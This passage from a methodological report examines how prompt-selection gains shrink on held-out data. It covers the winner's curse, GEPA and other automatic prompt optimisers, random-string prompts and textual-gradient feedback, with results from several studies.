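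The mix also raises a practical question, because the shop will use one prompt rather than choose randomly among ten. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues repeated the search ten times, and the mix scored 0.8 points lower on average than the prompt the search returned. In 40 of 44 combinations on philosophy and economics questions, the mix did worse than the default prompt, but that doesn't show that the best prompt on each shortlist did worse. SIREN is more useful to a researcher comparing search methods than to someone who has to pick a prompt.

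### Which remedy suits which budget

If the shop can't do more runs, it can calculate the chance baseline or apply Holm's correction to the results it has. It can also shrink the winner's lead over the average prompt by multiplying it by s²/(s² + e²), the share of the variation that comes from real differences. With 16 test cases, Hu and Tang found that the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking them, with s and e estimated from the same results, brought the average within 0.6 points of the true lead. The correction was much less precise for any single search.

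The shop can score the starting prompt and the winner on complaints it hasn't used, which takes about a hundred extra runs. Hu and Tang did this with 64 new cases, or 128 runs, which removed the bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is small enough to show when a 15-point gain is mostly luck, but too large to confirm a 3-point gain, which would take several hundred cases.

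Testing one prompt on the held-out set takes far fewer outputs than testing all 20. Detecting a 10-point gain takes about 190 complaints with one new prompt, or 380 outputs, because the shop runs both the old and new prompts on each complaint. With 20 new prompts, the stricter threshold raises this to about 360 complaints, and running all 21 prompts on each takes about 7,600 outputs. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) recommend a similar order, in which people explore prompts, select one and then evaluate it. They also advise setting a target score in advance, so that people know when to stop refining a prompt.

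If the shop has no unused complaints and can't collect more, it can choose a prompt on half of its cases and test it on the other half. This makes the estimate less inflated but leaves fewer cases for choosing. Hu and Tang tried this in searches with 16 cases, keeping a new prompt only if it did better on both halves. The final prompts were 1.6 points worse on average than those chosen using all 16 cases together, though the difference could be due to chance. With so few cases, collecting more is better than splitting them.

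A larger development set can also help the shop find a better prompt. When Hu and Tang used 256 cases instead of 16 to choose prompts for sorting questions into categories, one model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On mathematics problems, the larger set made no detectable difference. If the top few prompts are still too close to separate, the shop can choose the shortest one instead of paying for more tests.

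## What held-out tests show about automatic prompt optimisation

Automatic prompt optimisers are programs that write prompts, test them and keep those that score best. A prompt can score well by luck, whether a program or a person chose it, but optimisers record every prompt and its score. Researchers can therefore run the final prompt on held-out cases and see how much of the gain remains.

### Propose, score, keep, repeat

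Most optimisers run a loop in which a language model proposes a new prompt and the program scores it, keeping it if it beats the current one. Researchers usually call the cases used for this scoring the validation set. In this report's terms they are development cases, because they decide which prompts are kept.

GEPA, introduced in 2025, is one of the best-known optimisers. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, describe its loop. For the shop's summaries, one round would go like this:

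1. GEPA picks a prompt from a pool. To be eligible, a prompt must do especially well on some of the validation complaints, even if its average is lower than others'.
2. It runs the prompt on a few training complaints.
3. A second language model reads the complaints, the summaries and comments such as "order number missing", and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same few complaints and discards it if it does no better.
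5. Otherwise, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

DSPy, a library for building software from language-model calls, includes GEPA and several other optimisers. One of the others, MIPROv2, has a language model write a set of instructions at the start, then searches among them, using the scores so far to decide what to try next.

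Both optimisers return the winner of many comparisons, so the winner's curse affects their validation scores. Hu and Tang measured this effect by scoring the returned prompts on 600 held-out cases. They used Qwen3.5-4B to sort questions by type (TREC), sort bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows GEPA's average results, in points, with 16 validation cases.

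| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on validation cases | Gain on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Simple | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | Simple | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | Simple | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC | GEPA's earlier best | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77 | GEPA's earlier best | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 16 cases, each extra correct answer adds about 6 points, and a longer GEPA search collected 91 prompts, all scored on the same 16 cases. With 256 validation cases and a simple starting prompt, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. This doesn't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, because its developers measured them on separate test sets.

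The larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't clearly make its prompts better. On TREC, the held-out gain was about 19 points with either size. A small set lets GEPA try more prompts for the same money, which may have offset the less reliable choices. MIPROv2 chose from much the same instructions with either size, and on TREC it gained 11.4 points with 256 cases but only 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 cases, its prompts were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, though the validation scores showed a 5-point gain.

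### Random strings as prompts

An optimiser's proposals don't have to make sense. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested random text on nine classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They varied only the text between the input and the model's answer, where people often write "Answer:". They drew 160 random strings of tokens, scored each on 64 labelled examples and tested the best one on separate data. For one set of film reviews, the best string was "GAME paced".

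They compared the random strings with OPRO, an optimiser in which a language model proposes new prompts based on earlier ones and their scores. The table gives the average test accuracy over the nine tasks for two of the eight models.

| Text before the answer | GPT-2 Large | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| A random string, not selected | 46.9% | 60.8% |
| Best of 160 random strings | 62.3% | 75.5% |
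| Best text found by OPRO | 62.0% | 76.8% |

A typical random string did worse than "Answer:", but the best of 160 did much better, and the gain held on separate data. Overall, random strings selected this way came within 1% of the prompts that language models had optimised. Much of OPRO's gain may therefore have come from trying many candidates and keeping the best, rather than from the quality of its suggestions.

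"Answer:" was also easy to beat. On a task of sorting news articles, the share of random strings that did better averaged about 40% across four models and ranged from 14% to 71%. On ChatGPT, the strongest model tested, random strings and OPRO gained only 1 to 3 points.

Lu and colleagues also report that the best random string beat "Let's think step by step" on school mathematics, by 47.3% to 38.3%. That result is weaker, because they appear to have chosen and scored the strings on the same 64 problems. If all 160 strings had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would still have scored about 16 points above average by luck.

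Later work gives some support to simple searches. *SAGE* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues where a random search for good worked examples beat the leading methods for rewriting instructions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used GEPA to write openings for a model's answers to mathematics problems. The openings helped on the main test, but cues of a few tokens, found without using the correct answers, scored higher on all three tests. The study ran one GEPA search for each of two models, neither of which had been trained to follow instructions.

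### Better feedback or more draws?

When engineers train a neural network, they calculate a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each of the network's numbers to reduce its errors. Some prompt optimisers use "textual gradients" instead. They ask a language model how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce the revised answer, and finally have the model rewrite the prompt.

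Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test whether written feedback on a prompt acts like a gradient. They replaced the correct answers in the training examples with wrong ones. A real gradient would have pushed the prompt in the wrong direction, but they found no significant loss of accuracy. They suspect that the feedback mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning before answering, and little that was specific to any particular question.

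Melcer and colleagues also asked why it sometimes helps to check each new prompt on a validation set. The check can reject harmful edits and, if the optimiser proposes several prompts at a time, pick the best of them. To separate the two effects, they varied the number of candidates per step from one to five on a set of logic puzzles called Web of Lies. They ran 15 searches for each number, and 40 searches without validation.

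Validation clearly helped when there were five candidates (p = 0.0014) but made no detectable difference when there was only one (p = 0.44). Fifteen searches could miss a moderate benefit, so the single-candidate result doesn't prove that rejecting bad edits is useless. But accuracy tended to rise with the number of candidates (p = 0.0025), which suggests that the gain came mainly from drawing more candidates. These results come from one task, chosen because validation had worked unusually well on it.

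Sampling more prompts helps only if some of them are better than the starting prompt. When Melcer and colleagues had the model rephrase the starting prompt without changing its meaning, they found no improvement on any of their three tasks, with or without validation.

### Which answers changed

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (October 2026), Mitra and Mahmud counted the test cases that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini in up to three rounds. In each round, GPT-5 received all the training cases that the current prompt got right and all those it got wrong. From the second round, it also received a list of the training and validation cases that its last edit had fixed or broken. It never received the test cases.

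Of 19 searches, 17 returned an edited prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the test cases, so the test gain was about two-thirds of the validation gain. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and model | Validation gain | Test gain | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal details, GPT-4.1 mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
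| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Identifying hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Identifying hearsay, GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| General knowledge, six subjects, GPT-4o mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |

Across all 17 prompts, 101 results went from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. If the edits had done nothing, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 times. That figure assumes independent results, and these aren't fully independent because the two models answered the same questions. When each prompt is tested separately, only the one that gained 10 cases and lost none would pass Holm's correction for 17 tests.

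The first two prompts in the table account for more than half of the total test gain. The other 15 gained 6.4 points on validation and 2.5 on test, so for most of them the test gain was less than half the validation gain.

Luck explains some of the changed answers, but probably not most. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 instruction-following cases, one result changed, compared with ten when they ran an edited prompt.

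The validation gains were too high partly because GPT-5 used the validation cases to write its edits. In an earlier experiment on hearsay, a prompt written without access to the test cases raised test accuracy from 69% to 73%. When GPT-5 received the test cases as feedback, accuracy on them rose to 95%.

### A research agent on new topics

The other study, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026), was designed to keep that kind of leak out of the test. The agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. GEPA rewrote two of the agent's prompts, one for planning and writing and one for searching. A report scored 0 if its answer was wrong. Otherwise its score, up to 1, depended mainly on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims.

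Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for the held-out test, with no topic in more than one group. The validation score rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. The held-out score rose by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.051 to 0.107. Of the 500 held-out tasks, the new prompts did better on 287, worse on 147 and the same on 66.

The largest losses came when the agent gave a wrong answer and its score fell to 0. The new prompts told it to put the answer first, which sometimes made it commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

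Two more searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same 500 tasks, so the improvement didn't depend on one lucky search. A search's validation gain was a poor guide to its held-out gain. The search with the smallest validation gain, 0.147, had the second-largest held-out gain.

Nearly half of the text in the winning prompts was an answer key to the training questions. The answer key probably doesn't explain the gap between validation and test, because the prompts gained only 0.090 on the training questions, about the same as on new topics. That figure is rough because it is based on only 24 questions.

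Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to choosing the best prompt by noisy scores on 24 tasks. The size of the gap is consistent with this. On the held-out tasks, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.065 for 24 tasks. The highest-scoring of six equally good new prompts would look about 0.08 better than it was, if their errors were independent. The average gap over the three searches was 0.106.

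### What the surviving gains consist of

Some of the gains that hold up on new cases come from the output format. Giummarra and colleagues used GEPA on 250 competition mathematics problems and gained 5.6 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The new prompt required only the final answer, in a box, with exact values instead of decimals. The share of answers that the scoring software could read rose by 3.6 points, which could account for more than half of the gain. A more readable format is useful if other software has to process the answers, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

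Format also matters on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports that 57 of 126 wrong answers were too long, for example a full sentence when the expected answer was "no".

Other edits shift a decision threshold, as many of the toxicity prompts in Marchenko and Somov's study did. One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for the Web of Lies puzzles stated that they always have a definite answer, although the right answer is occasionally "unknown". This raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. The gain was real for that mix of puzzles, but the prompt could lower accuracy if more of them had no definite answer.

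Edits can also add a procedure that the model wasn't following. The instruction-following prompt that fixed 12 cases and broke 2 told the model to list every requirement and check its draft against the list. The research agent's new prompts told it to attach one citation to each claim and check that the cited page supported that claim.

A person might have written such rules without an optimiser. Lumer and colleagues report that a version they call hand-written recovered 57% of the gain, but they made it by deleting the answer key from GEPA's prompts, so it doesn't show what someone would have written without seeing those prompts. Its gain on 100 tasks was 0.047, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.106, so the 57% is very uncertain.

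The feedback GEPA receives may determine whether it finds rules like these. When Lumer and colleagues replaced comments on each part of the score with a single number, the average held-out gain fell from 0.075 to −0.021. They ran only two searches with each kind of feedback.

Notes about individual training cases seem less useful. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195, many of them lessons from particular tasks, and that the longer prompt hurt performance on later tasks.

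### When the starting prompt wins

Giummarra and colleagues found nothing that beat a one-line prompt on HotpotQA. With Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. With DeepSeek, GEPA produced a new prompt that scored 0.6 points lower on 500 held-out questions, a difference that could easily be chance. A longer prompt written by a person scored about 2 points lower on both models. SkillOpt, which edits a page of instructions placed before the prompt, lowered the score by 3.2 points with Qwen and 6.2 with DeepSeek.

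SkillOpt's loss with Qwen followed a gain of 15.6 points on the cases used for selection. The score before editing was 0.62 on those cases and 0.82 on the held-out questions, a gap too large to be explained by luck. The baselines differed because SkillOpt's search began with a short page of instructions, while the held-out baseline had none. Part of the 15.6-point gain may therefore have come from undoing harm caused by the starting instructions.

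On DeepSeek's mathematics problems, SkillOpt and GEPA both showed gains of 6 points during the search. Luck alone would typically produce about that much for SkillOpt, and its gain on the held-out test was only 0.4 points. GEPA tried fewer prompts on more cases, so its gain was well above what luck would typically produce, and it persisted on the test.

Optimisers tend to help most when the starting prompt is weak. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, neither of the two optimisers improved a prompt that a person had already tuned. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) started SIMBA, one of DSPy's optimisers, from a paraphrase of the default instruction, and the results stayed close to the baseline.

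*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no significant gain in accuracy from prompt search on frontier reasoning models. Six optimisation methods tied on 190 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but a sample that small could easily miss a gain of a few points.

Prompt optimisation can produce different results even on the same test. GEPA's developers report that it raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 49.3% to 59.3%, with each score averaged over five runs. Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser lowered the same model's score on the same problems from 53.3% to 50.0%, a difference of one problem. The optimisers and starting prompts were different, so the two results don't contradict each other.

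### Does it matter if a good prompt was a lucky find?

The test of a lucky find, as with a placebo edit, is whether it works on new cases. If "GAME paced" works on film reviews that weren't used to choose it, it is a good prompt for those reviews, however it was found.

If nobody understands why a prompt works, nobody can predict where else it will work. When Lu and colleagues moved the best random strings for GPT-2 XL to other tasks, most averaged lower than "Answer:". A rule such as "check that the cited page supports the claim" at least suggests where it should help. But even a sensible rule needs a test. The hearsay prompt was a clear six-step legal procedure, yet it gained 20 points on validation and only one correct answer on the test.
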